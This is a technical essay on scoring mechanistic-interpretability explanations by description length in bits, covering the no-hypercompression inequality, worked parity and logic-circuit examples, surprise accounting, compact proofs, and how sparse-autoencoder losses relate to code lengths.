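Counting the bits needed to state an explanation can penalize false explanations because few explanations can have short codes. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−code length) over all explanations cannot exceed 1. Each explanation with a code of k bits or fewer adds at least 2⁻ᵏ to this sum, so at most 2ᵏ explanations can have codes that short. For example, at most 16,384 explanations can have codes of 14 bits or fewer, however many features and rules people invent.

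Choosing features and rules together multiplies the number of candidates, and stating the choice takes correspondingly more bits. Suppose a researcher can choose among 1,000 dictionaries and, for each one, 1,000 circuits. Stating the dictionary takes about 10 bits and the circuit about 10 more, so picking out one of the million pairs takes about 20 bits. If all the pairs are wrong, each has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of saving 20 bits on the residual. With a million pairs, the best could easily save that much by chance, but the 20 bits needed to state the pair cancel the saving.

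### Why accidental fits rarely shorten the total

The general form of this argument is the *no-hypercompression inequality*. It needs a baseline, which is a probability distribution P₀ for the data if there were nothing to explain. A dataset x takes −log₂ P₀(x) bits under the baseline's code. Let L(x) be the shortest total description length of x under any explanation, counting features, rules and residual. If the data come from the baseline, the probability that L(x) is at least s bits shorter than −log₂ P₀(x) is at most 2⁻ˢ.

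The proof has four steps:

1. For any one explanation E, the codes for all possible datasets obey the Kraft inequality, and so do the codes for the explanations themselves. Adding up 2^(−L(E) − L(x | E)) over every explanation and every dataset therefore gives at most 1.
2. Keeping only the shortest message for each dataset removes terms from that sum. So 2^(−L(x)), added up over all datasets, is also at most 1.
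3. If the shortest message for x beats the baseline by at least s bits, then L(x) ≤ −log₂ P₀(x) − s. This rearranges to P₀(x) ≤ 2⁻ˢ × 2^(−L(x)).
4. The probability of drawing such a dataset is the sum of P₀(x) over all of them. By steps 2 and 3, that sum is at most 2⁻ˢ.

The proof holds however the researcher searched, even if they tried a billion pairs or retrained the dictionary every time the circuit came out badly. At best they would find the shortest message, and step 2 already allows for that. Grünwald's bound for coin tosses is the special case in which every string is equally likely.

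### What the guarantee requires

The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. If a researcher adds "parity" to the list of available rules only after discovering that a network computes it, the inequality does not apply to the result.

The message also has to include every choice that the receiver needs for decoding, such as the size of the dictionary. Grünwald gives a simple code for whole numbers of any size, in which k takes 2 log₂ k + 1 bits, so a dictionary size of 25,000 takes about 30 bits. The message can leave out the sparsity weight λ and the random seed, however many values the researcher tried, because the receiver doesn't need them for decoding.

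Beating a baseline is evidence only against that baseline. The GPT-2 SAE saves 68 bits per token over a simple Gaussian code, which comes to about 20 billion bits over 300 million tokens after subtracting the bits for the dictionary. The probability of such a saving under the baseline is practically zero, but principal components might save more. Bloem and de Rooij (2017), in *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression*, use the inequality to look for motifs, small patterns of connections that recur in a large network. They caution that rejecting the baseline is not evidence for the pattern that beat it.

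Most baselines also have parameters that must be estimated from the data, and Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023) warn in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* that the inequality may then fail. Encoding the parameters lengthens the baseline's code, so an explanation could beat the baseline by roughly that many bits even if it identifies no real structure. Bloem and de Rooij avoid this problem by comparing with a lower bound on the code lengths of all the baselines in a family.

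Bénichou and colleagues tested how well this kind of score rejects chance patterns in a search for motifs of three to five neurons in the wiring diagrams of animal brains. There are about 9,600 possible motifs of this size, so their code adds 13.2 bits to name each one it uses, plus more bits to record how often and where it occurs. They first ran the search on random networks with the same general statistics as part of a fruit fly larva's brain, and it found no motifs. Conventional significance tests found spurious motifs whenever the researcher assumed the wrong baseline, even with a correction for the number of candidates.

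The guarantee also shows when there are too few data to support any explanation. The outputs of an XOR network amount to four bits, so no explanation longer than four bits can reduce the total description length. Specifying one of the 45,543 sets of thresholds and gates that Méloux and colleagues found takes 15.5 bits.

### The parity of ten bits

One example is a network that reads ten bits and outputs their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The target is the network's output on all 1,024 possible inputs, which the receiver already knows. With a fair coin as the baseline, the outputs take 1,024 bits.

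One explanation uses the ten input bits as its features and "parity" as its rule. The features need no definition. If the code offers 16 kinds of rule, naming one takes 4 bits, and stating which of the ten inputs it applies to takes another 10.

Another explanation has a single feature, "the answer", which it defines by a table of the feature's value on every input. Its rule, "the output equals the feature", takes 1 bit to distinguish from "the output is the opposite of the feature".

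| Bits | Feature definitions | Rule | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Parity of the inputs | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Table of answers | 1,024 | 1 | 0 | 1,025 |

If feature definitions are not counted, the table takes 1 bit and the other explanation takes 14. Counting them makes the table more than a thousand bits longer than the other explanation, and slightly longer than using no explanation at all. The table has the same flaw as the memorising dictionary, because it moves the whole computation into the definition of a feature.

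The parity rule also needs enough data to justify its length. If the receiver wants only 12 of the outputs, they take 12 bits under the baseline, so a 14-bit explanation is too long. Rejecting it is correct because, if the outputs were coin tosses, each of the 16,384 rules in this code would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching all 12, and about four would be expected to fit. With 40 outputs, parity saves 26 bits, and the probability that any rule of this length fits by chance is below one in 60 million.

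### Features that hide the computation

The table is easy to detect because it is long, but a researcher can hide the same computation in far fewer bits by having the network perform it.

Suppose the parity network has ten hidden neurons. The first is 1 when at least one input is 1, the second is 1 when at least two are, and so on up to ten. An eleventh neuron, the answer neuron, adds the odd-numbered hidden neurons and subtracts the even-numbered ones. When three inputs are 1, it computes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The network's output copies the answer neuron.

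A feature can also be defined as "the value of the answer neuron". Naming one neuron out of eleven takes 3.5 bits, and the rule "the output equals the feature" takes 1 bit. This explanation makes no errors and totals 4.5 bits, a third of the length of the parity explanation, but it leaves out everything the network does before its last step.

The no-hypercompression inequality still holds, because 4.5 bits are not a complete message. A receiver who has only those bits doesn't know the neuron's value on any input. Sending the values takes one bit per input, which brings the total to about 1,029 bits. A receiver who has the network can look up both the values and the outputs, so no message is needed. The score defined at the start counts the activity of every feature that no rule determines. Scoring only the definitions and rules leaves out those bits, because it treats the features' values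 as given.

An SAE's encoder creates a similar gap. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the feature activities and the decoder, but not the encoder, since the receiver never uses it. This is correct for sending activations, and the inequality applies in full. But the message then covers only what the decoder does with a feature, and leaves out any claim about what makes the feature active. A feature that is active on half of all inputs, always at the same strength, takes one bit per input whether its encoder reads a single input bit or computes the parity of ten.

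### Three ways to close the gap

The obvious remedy is to count the encoder's bits. In the parity network, the answer neuron's encoder consists of all 110 weights and 11 thresholds between the inputs and that neuron, which take 847 bits at 7 bits per number. The parity explanation then has the best score by a wide margin.

This remedy is much weaker for SAEs. The GPT-2 SAE's encoder has about as many parameters as its decoder, so over 300 million tokens it adds less than half a bit per token. Even an encoder of 10 billion bits would add only 33 bits per token. The encoder also takes as input activations that earlier layers have already computed, so counting its bits leaves out the computation in those layers, where a feature like the answer neuron would get its value.

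A researcher can instead require encoders to be linear. This excludes the lookup tables that Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on. It also excludes parity if the encoder reads the inputs directly, because parity is uncorrelated with each input bit, so the best linear prediction is always ½. But if the encoder reads the ten hidden neurons, parity is their sum with alternating signs. Specifying a plus, a minus or a zero for each neuron takes 15.8 bits. A linear map can do little computation itself, but it can still read out whatever the network has already computed.

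The third remedy is to require rules that derive every feature from earlier ones, all the way back to the inputs. An explanation that points at the answer neuron must then also state that each hidden neuron checks for a minimum number of 1s. Each hidden neuron's rule takes 4 bits for the kind of rule, 10 for the inputs and 3.3 for the minimum, so the ten rules take 173 bits. The answer neuron's rule takes 20 bits and the output's takes 1, for a total of 194.

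That is an accurate account of the network, but it is 180 bits longer than "parity". If the target is only the outputs, the shorter explanation should be preferred, because nothing in the data depends on how the network reaches its answer. If the target also includes the hidden neurons' values, the full account becomes the shorter one. Someone who knows only the parity of an input still needs at least 1.7 bits per input to specify those values, or about 1,750 bits over all inputs. The parity explanation then takes more than 1,760 bits, while the full account still takes 194.

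Of these remedies, only deriving every feature removes the hiding place. Gauderis and colleagues have a related requirement that the way an explanation splits up a network be consistent with the behaviour of the whole. Deriving every feature is also the hardest remedy to apply, because the known features of one layer in a language model only partly determine those of the next, so much of the derivation would end up in the residual. A practical compromise is to leave some features underived and count the bits for their activity on each input. The total then shows how much of the computation the rules leave out.

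### Searching jointly or in sequence

Most researchers choose a dictionary first and look for circuits afterwards. A joint search considers every combination of dictionary and circuit, including the one that the step-by-step search would find, so its shortest total can never be longer. The following made-up case shows where the gain comes from:

| Bits | Features | Rules | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
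| Dictionary with the shortest features | 5,000 | 900 | 2,000 | 7,900 |
| Dictionary that suits the circuit | 5,200 | 300 | 2,000 | 7,500 |

A researcher who compares only the features picks the 5,000-bit dictionary and ends up with a more complicated circuit. The other dictionary takes 200 more bits to describe but saves 600 bits on rules, so the total is 400 bits shorter. If its features had taken 5,700 bits, the total would have been 100 bits longer despite the simpler circuit. Similarly, adjusting a feature to make a favourite circuit fit better is an improvement only if it saves more bits on the residual than it adds to the feature's definition.

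These comparisons concern the shortest possible totals, which no search of a large network will find. A joint search that stops at a local minimum can end up with a longer total than a sequential search. It avoids this if it starts from the sequential result and accepts only changes that shorten the total.

Bénichou and colleagues searched jointly for a basic code and a set of motifs to describe a wiring diagram, but not for features, because the neurons were given in advance. Their four basic codes differ in whether they use the number of connections per neuron and the frequency of two-way connections. Different basic codes led to different motifs, so they ran the search 100 times with each code and kept the shortest total description. For the whole brain of a fruit fly larva, the best combination of code and motifs was 28,793 bits shorter than the best code without motifs. For eight wiring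 diagrams of a worm's head, the best code had no motifs.

Choosing the dictionary before the circuit does not by itself reduce the risk of an accidental fit. If a researcher uses the same data to pick one of 1,000 dictionaries and then one of 1,000 circuits, any of the million pairs could have been selected, so the message still needs 20 bits to specify the pair. Using separate data for the two steps reduces the risk, because the dictionary is fixed before anyone looks at the second dataset. On that dataset, the 10 bits for the circuit are enough. The same is true for someone who looks for circuits with a published SAE, unless they switch to another SAE because the first circuit looked untidy.

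### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a different count, also in bits. It measures how surprising a network's behaviour still is once someone has the explanation, then adds the number of coincidences that the explanation itself relies on. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this count to a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

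| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which makes 256 TRUEs in a row much less surprising. The NOT gates are arranged so that corresponding points in the two halves tend to have opposite values, which raises the probability of TRUE to about 78%. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE.

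The pattern of NOT gates alone lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but together with the pattern of AND and OR gates it lowers the total by 84 bits. A step-by-step search that required a clear gain at each step would have stopped at a total of 107 bits.

A two-part code for the 256 outputs would use the hypothesis "always TRUE", which takes a bit or two and doesn't mention the gates. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and the explanation has to account for why that particular circuit always outputs TRUE. This also keeps an explanation from scoring well by just pointing at a neuron. In the parity network, knowing that the output copies the answer neuron doesn't make it less surprising that the answer neuron is right on all 1,024 inputs, so nearly all the surprise remains.

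However, the 23 bits don't fully account for the search. They cover the final gate and whether each of 22 pairs is the same or different, but not the decision to compare the two halves, which the explainer made after looking at the circuit. The numbers also depend on the assumption that AND and OR gates are equally likely by default, and there is no equally natural assumption about the weights of a trained network.

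ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC also accepts a lookup table as an explanation when nothing else has a lower total. It planned to give an explanation free parameters and train them to minimise total surprise. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the current aim of this research is to predict a network's outputs with methods that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. Under that aim, explanations are judged by what they can predict, with no limit on their length in bits.

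### Compact proofs

Another way to measure an explanation is to use it in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy. The length of the proof replaces the bits for features and rules, and the gap between the bound and the true accuracy replaces the residual. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this works for explanations from any method, because the verifier needs only the weights and the explanation.

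They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this account into proofs and estimated how many arithmetic operations it takes to check each one:

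| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The 95.3% proof requires checking only sequences with at most three different numbers. A sequence with four different numbers is covered by the simpler sequences that use only those numbers and keep the same largest and last numbers. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original sequence. Among the shortest proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that more closely matched the simplified account of attention.

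Proofs deal with the joint choice differently from code lengths. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and picking the best one needs no correction, because each guarantee is true however many others they tried. A wrong explanation leads to a weak bound, never a false one. Pointing at a neuron doesn't help by itself, since the proof still has to establish what the neuron does. Checking the parity network takes 1,024 inputs for someone who knows nothing about the hidden neurons, but 11 cases for someone who shows that these neurons depend only on the number of 1s.

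But proof length measures the work of checking, so it can differ greatly from description length. A rule that takes a few bits to state may take a long time to run. Gross and colleagues also don't count the written argument connecting the calculation to the theorem, on the grounds that it is much shorter than the calculation.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. One of the matrices that control attention is very close to a rank-one matrix, and it is the product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of these separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. ARC expects this to make proofs unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact. ARC's own estimate for the same network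 assumes no interaction unless someone has pointed one out. This estimate is much closer to the true accuracy, but it isn't a guarantee.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Each step requires the *feature transition error*, which is the distance between what the layer computes from the reconstructed activations and what the crosscoder reconstructs for the next layer. This error measures how well the features follow from earlier ones, much as the third remedy requires. The layer can also magnify any earlier error. If every layer can double an error, an error in the first could be 2,048 times larger eleven layers later. The resulting bounds are informative for single MLP layers but still worthless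 for a complete language model.

Part of the transition error arises when several features act on the same neuron. In a model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature activity there. Adding a penalty on the other features during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. With a stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. This is a joint choice in practice, because training changes the features to make the layer's rules simpler. The reconstruction loss measures part of the downside. At a still higher penalty, the full crosscoder lost half of its original fidelity in that layer. But the penalty and the loss are not measured in bits, so the researcher has to decide how to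 weigh them.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A code makes it unlikely that even one explanation passes by accident. This standard can be too strict for someone who wants a list of promising features and can tolerate a few mistakes. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false.

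The method gives every feature a *knockoff*, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label to be predicted. It then trains a classifier on the real features and the knockoffs together. If a feature is irrelevant, its knockoff is just as likely to get the larger weight. The number of knockoffs with much larger weights than their originals therefore estimates how many originals have much larger weights than their knockoffs by luck.

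Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M. The label marked each film-review sentence as positive or negative. The test covered the 512 features with the highest average activity on 4,096 sentences and selected 129 of them, with a target rate of 10% false selections. About 13 of the 129 could therefore be false.

A code that gives all 512 features names of equal length would add 9 bits for each feature named, whatever the results for the others. With knockoffs, the threshold can be lower if many features clearly beat their knockoffs, because the few that do so by chance make up a smaller share of the list.

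Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't show this, because a feature may carry a signal too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences. The 10% limit also depends on the knockoffs imitating the features' distribution correctly, but the knockoffs are Gaussian, while SAE activities are never negative and are often exactly zero. The experiment covers one small model, one dataset and one random seed.

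A feature also has to meet a much weaker standard to pass the test than to belong in a circuit. A selected feature helps predict the label, but the network may not use it, and the method doesn't examine rules between features. The 10% limit holds here because the dictionary was fixed before the test. If someone retrained the SAE on the same labelled sentences until more features passed, the features would be fitted to the labels but their knockoffs would not, and the limit would no longer hold.

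## Comparison with reconstruction-plus-sparsity losses

Both terms of the usual SAE loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|, become code lengths if the sender and receiver agree on two particular codes, so the loss is a description length with some terms missing.

### The loss as a message

For the corrections, suppose they agree on a Gaussian code with a fixed variance v. The corrections then take log₂ e × ‖x − x̂‖² / 2v bits, plus a constant. For the activities, suppose they agree on a Laplace code, in which the probability of an activity falls exponentially with its size. An activity z takes log₂ e × |z| / b bits plus a constant, where b is the average size that the code assumes. Adding the two gives

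bits = (log₂ e / 2v) × (‖x − x̂‖² + (2v/b) Σ |zᵢ|) + constant

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the SAE loss with λ = 2v/b. When v and b are fixed, minimising the loss also minimises the number of bits. The example at the start had a loss of 0.29 with λ = 0.1. One pair of values that gives this λ is v = 0.05 and b = 1, which makes the message 4.2 bits longer than the constant.

Researchers usually set λ according to how sparse they want the features to be. When the loss is treated as a code length, λ expresses an assumption about the data. Raising it tenfold amounts to expecting ten times the error variance or activities a tenth of the size.

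The Laplace code suits SAE features poorly, however, because it has no short way to encode an inactive feature. If the GPT-2 SAE's features are all active equally often and an active one averages 64 on a scale of 128 levels, the best code of this type takes 0.69 bits per feature, or about 17,000 bits per token, which is three times as many as the raw activations take. A code that first specifies which features are active takes about 1,100 bits per token. So minimising the loss can be sensible even though its value, converted to bits, is useless as a measure of compression.

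### The missing terms

| Part of the message | In the SAE loss | In a full description length |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Squared error at a fixed variance | Bits at the variance that fits best |
| Sizes of the activities | λ times their sum | About 7 bits per active feature |
| Which features are active | No separate term | About 10 bits per active feature |
| Dictionary | Nothing | 134 million bits, once |
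| Rules | Nothing | Depends on the circuit |
| Scales v and b | Hidden in λ | A few numbers, once |

The figures are for the GPT-2 SAE. Fel and colleagues show how the third row could enter a loss. They assume that each feature is active with a small probability π and that an active feature is equally likely to take any value in some range. Under these assumptions, the most probable activities minimise squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active feature, which is an L0 penalty. The penalty depends on log((1 − π)/π), which is 8.6 bits for the GPT-2 SAE, plus the bits for the value itself. If the dictionary doubled in size and L0 stayed at 65, each feature would be active half as often and the penalty would rise by one bit. Training both SAEs with the same λ leaves out this increase.

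The scales matter because the best variance v changes as the SAE improves. If the squared error falls from 0.08 to 0.04 and then to 0.02, the loss falls by 0.04 and then by 0.02. If we refit v each time, each halving shortens the description by 384 bits in 768 dimensions.

The L1 penalty also depends on the scale of the activities. Halving every activity and doubling the length of every feature direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions, as in the version of the loss given in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). A bit count doesn't need this constraint, because halved activities have to be rounded in steps half as large to keep the same accuracy, so they take the same number of bits.

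Even with fixed lengths, the L1 penalty makes activities too small. If a single feature with activity a accounts for an activation, the loss is lowest when the SAE gives that feature an activity of a − λ/2, so with λ at 0.1 the SAE understates the activity by 0.05. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) give this shrinkage and features that stop being active as reasons to avoid such penalties in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Many newer SAEs have no L1 term. They keep the K largest activities, set the rest to zero, and minimise only the squared error.

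The loss and the bit count rank two such SAEs the same way if they have the same K and dictionary size. Both SAEs then need the same number of bits for names, activities and directions, so under the equal-variance Gaussian code, the one with the smaller error has the shorter message. The two measures can disagree only when K or dictionary size differs, and a researcher has to make such comparisons to choose a dictionary.

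Ramírez and Sapiro had filled most of the gaps by 2011. Their code for an image patch gives, in order, the number of active features, which ones they are, their signs at one bit each, and their sizes. They average over exponential codes with many different scales rather than assuming a value for b, and the resulting length grows with the logarithm of the activity. With their settings, raising an activity from 0 to 100 adds 6.3 bits and raising it from 100 to 200 adds another 3, whereas an L1 penalty would add the same amount both times.

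They also split the error into Gaussian measurement noise and systematic modelling errors, which follow a Laplace distribution. Large errors then take fewer bits than under a Gaussian code, so a few outliers have less influence. Neural activations contain no measurement noise, so by this reasoning squared error may be the wrong choice for SAEs. Their framework can also include dependencies between neighbouring patches, which are a simple kind of rule.

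### Feature splitting

Feature splitting is useful when it adds a distinction that a smaller SAE had missed. Ayonrinde and colleagues give an example of undesirable splitting, in which an SAE learns dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. They use a toy case to compare how splitting affects sparsity and description length.

Take two on/off features, A and B, each active on 10% of tokens. One SAE has a feature for each and adds the two directions when both are active. Another SAE has three features that never occur together: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well. If A and B are independent, they coincide on 1% of tokens:

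| | A and B kept apart | Conjunction has its own feature |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: L0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Independent: average L1 | 0.20 | 0.194 |
| Independent: bits per token | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Together on 8% of tokens: L0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Together on 8% of tokens: average L1 | 0.20 | 0.153 |
| Together on 8% of tokens: bits per token | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The bit counts are the sums of the features' entropies. Keeping A and B separate takes 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits in both cases. When they are independent, splitting takes slightly more, 2 × 0.436 for the two narrower features plus 0.081 for the conjunction, or 0.953 bits. L0 is always lower after splitting, because one active feature replaces two. The L1 figures assume perpendicular directions of length 1, so the conjunction has an activation of √2, while the activations of the separate features add up to 2. Training an SAE with either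 penalty therefore favors splitting even when A and B are independent.

Description length favors splitting only if the features coincide often enough. In this example, this happens once A and B are active together on only about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of 0.16. Many related concepts in ordinary text are surely more strongly correlated.

Counting the dictionary means that splitting must save more bits to be worthwhile. The third direction takes 5,376 bits at GPT-2's width, so even in the 8% case splitting shortens the total description only after about 21,000 tokens. This can rule out splitting in a small dataset, but not in one of 300 million tokens. The simpler per-token formula, L0 × (B + log₂ D), does not discourage splitting. In a dictionary of 25,000 features, the fall in L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 saves 0.22 bits per token, while adding one more feature to the dictionary adds only about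 0.004.

A rule relating A and B removes the reason to split. Suppose the sender transmits A first, then uses one code for B when A is active and another when it is not. If A and B coincide on 8% of tokens, this takes 0.680 bits per token, less than either SAE. Stating the rule takes about 36 bits, the same as an edge in a circuit, and saves 0.258 bits per token compared with no rule, so it shortens the total description after about 140 tokens. This holds in general because sending A and then B given A takes exactly the entropy of the pair, and no code for the same information has a lower average length. The 0.685 bits looked attractive only because the code had no other way to express that A and B tend to occur together.

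### Animals and birds

Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar comparison for concepts in a hierarchy, such as "bird" within "animal". A conventional SAE tends to learn a "bird" feature and an "other animal" feature, because then only one is active at a time. The alternative is an "animal" feature that is active for every animal, and a "bird" feature that the sender mentions only when "animal" is active.

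If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the conventional features take 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits, where H is the entropy of an on/off feature. The hierarchy takes H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5) = 0.569 bits. Its L0 is higher, at 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 instead of 0.10. (The paper's expression would give 0.60 because it adds the share of animals that are birds, but L0 should use the share of all tokens that concern birds.) A sparsity penalty therefore strongly favours the conventional features, while description length favours the hierarchy.

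The saving is less than 1%, though. It would be larger for common concepts, but most SAE features are rare. If animals appeared on half of all tokens and birds on a quarter, the hierarchy would take 1.5 bits and the conventional SAE 1.62. The example also leaves out the strength of each active feature. Adding 7 bits per active feature to encode it brings the totals to 1.27 bits for the conventional SAE and 1.62 for the hierarchy, which reverses the order. To justify its extra bits, the hierarchy would then need to reduce the residual or let the bird feature's strength be derived from the animal feature's.

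The issue matters in practice because an "other animal" feature, which is active for animals except birds, is easily mistaken for an "animal" feature. Someone who looks at its most active examples sees dogs, horses and fish and labels it "animal". If they then use it to detect animals, they miss every bird. Researchers call this absorption, because the narrow "bird" feature has absorbed part of the broad "animal" feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that the best dictionary must meet under a standard dictionary-learning objective, and uses them to explain both hierarchical splitting and absorption. On this account, both result from optimizing the objective itself, so better training would not remove them. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the tests covered only pairs and subsets of features.

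### The experiment on handwritten digits

The toy cases show that sparsity and description length can disagree. To test whether description length picks better features, Ayonrinde and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities that all reached the same mean squared error on test data, 0.0150, and computed the number of bits needed to describe each SAE's activities.

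The widest and sparsest SAEs needed many bits to specify which features were active, and their features looked like whole digits, close to copies of images in the dataset. The narrow SAEs had to send values for many active features, which looked like small fragments or dots. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. Minimising L0 alone would have favoured the SAEs whose features were close to copies of the images.

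This result is encouraging, but it is very little evidence. The SAEs compressed images, so there was no neural network to explain and no way to test the features by intervention. The judgement that strokes are the right features came from looking at a sample of them. People already think of digits as made of strokes, so these features were easy to recognise, but few concepts inside a language model have such an obvious breakdown.

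The count also omitted the bits needed to describe the dictionary. At 5 bits per number, a dictionary of 1,000 features with 784 numbers each adds about 65 bits per image when spread over MNIST's 60,000 training images. Including it would have moved the minimum towards narrower SAEs. Nobody has checked whether the features at that minimum still look like strokes.

### Naming features in blocks

In June 2026, Fel and colleagues ran a larger test on DINOv3, using groups of directions that are active together. They call these groups blocks and the models that use them block-sparse featurizers. A block can represent a concept that varies in several ways, such as the orientation of a curve, without a separate feature for every variation.

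The earlier figures for blocks of three showed the saving from using one name for a whole block. Other sizes compare as follows, again with 48 of 24,576 directions active:

| Directions per block | Active blocks | Bits to name them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary SAE) | 48 of 24,576 | 497 |
| 2 | 24 of 12,288 | 247 |
| 3 | 16 of 8,192 | 164 |
| 4 | 12 of 6,144 | 122 |
| 16 | 3 of 1,536 | 29 |

Most of the saving comes from going from one direction to two, which saves 250 bits. Going from three to four saves only 42. Large blocks are also less flexible, because using one direction for an input means using the whole block. These two effects help explain why the shortest total is at a moderate block size.

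Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on the last layer of DINOv3, which represents each patch of an image as 768 numbers. The block sizes ranged from 1 to 32 and the dictionaries from 4,096 to 32,768 blocks. Reconstruction improved whenever they made anything larger, so they could not choose a size from error alone. To decide how much error to tolerate, they coarsened the activations until the model's performance dropped. Classification and segmentation did not get worse until about 20% of the variance was gone, but depth estimation got worse at about 10%.

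The best block size of two to four applies to the 20% level and the main design, which keeps the directions in a block perpendicular. A second design, without that constraint, had its minimum between one and three, so in some settings an ordinary SAE, which has a block size of one, did as well as any larger block size. The third design applied a penalty that closely resembles L1 to whole blocks. It tolerated the largest blocks, but a block with 16 available directions used only about 17% of them. Across the designs, the average block had two to four effective dimensions even when it had room for 16.

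The study has better checks than the MNIST experiment. On synthetic data made from known shapes, blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for an SAE. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, a single block followed curves through all orientations, whereas SAEs use a separate feature for each narrow range of angles. This is another example of feature splitting, which description length does discourage here because the code can keep related directions together using few bits.

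### Do shorter codes have better features?

A convincing test would compute the full description lengths of many SAEs and check whether those with shorter descriptions do better when people interpret their features or intervene on them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with code lengths in bits. *Evaluating Explanations* defines conciseness as the number of bits needed to encode the feature activities, but this is a definition, not a test of whether shorter descriptions are more useful. Several studies come close to such a test, using different approaches.

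Fel and colleagues looked for the single feature or block that best detects each class in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Blocks detected the classes better than SAE features at every level of sparsity, so the featurizers with shorter codes also matched human categories better. However, the comparison held the number of active units equal, and an active block of three carries three numbers while an SAE feature carries one.

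Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that brevity and clarity conflict. A feature is polysemantic if it mixes several concepts. They prove that requiring an SAE to be less polysemantic can never lower the best achievable L0 at a given error. In their toy model, this requirement raises the best achievable L0 whenever the best SAE is polysemantic. They measure length by L0 rather than bits, but the same reasoning would apply to many codes, because when two concepts often occur together, one feature for the pair is shorter than two separate features.

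Mencattini and colleagues work out a case with three concepts, i, j and k, and an SAE with room for only two features. The SAE can represent j and k separately, or use one feature for "i and j together" and another for k. The second option has lower error if j occurs with i more often than without it. So if j appears with i on 6% of inputs and without i on 4%, the best SAE mixes i and j. They conclude that the mixing is due to the data as much as the method. Their model assumes that the real concepts are perpendicular directions, which makes the mathematics tractable but may not be true in a language model.

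They then used the theory to test nine published SAE metrics, and none clearly passed. They reason that if a metric measures mixing correctly, SAEs with lower L0 and lower error should usually look more mixed. One of the nine is the automated interpretability score, for which a language model describes a feature from examples and then predicts which new texts activate it. On one set of SAEs for Google's language model Gemma, those with lower L0 and lower error looked less mixed by this score in 89% of comparisons.

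Mencattini and colleagues treat this as evidence against the metrics, but it could equally be evidence for short codes. Of two SAEs with dictionaries of the same size, the one with lower L0 and lower error has the shorter message, and such SAEs were easier to interpret according to the automated score. Their theorem is about the best possible SAE within given limits, whereas a trained SAE with higher L0 and higher error may simply be worse. Deciding between these interpretations would require features whose true meaning is known.

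Other work has compared interpretability with sparsity and reconstruction only. *MedSAE* (2025), which studies a model of medical images, reports that SAEs that balanced the two better generally had more class-specific features. Beyond a certain sparsity, the features became less specific again, as the MNIST experiment would suggest. *CE-Bench* (2025) found a negative correlation between sparsity and interpretability across types of SAE, and then added a sparsity penalty to its score. The penalty may bring the score closer to other benchmarks, but the score can no longer serve as independent evidence about sparsity.

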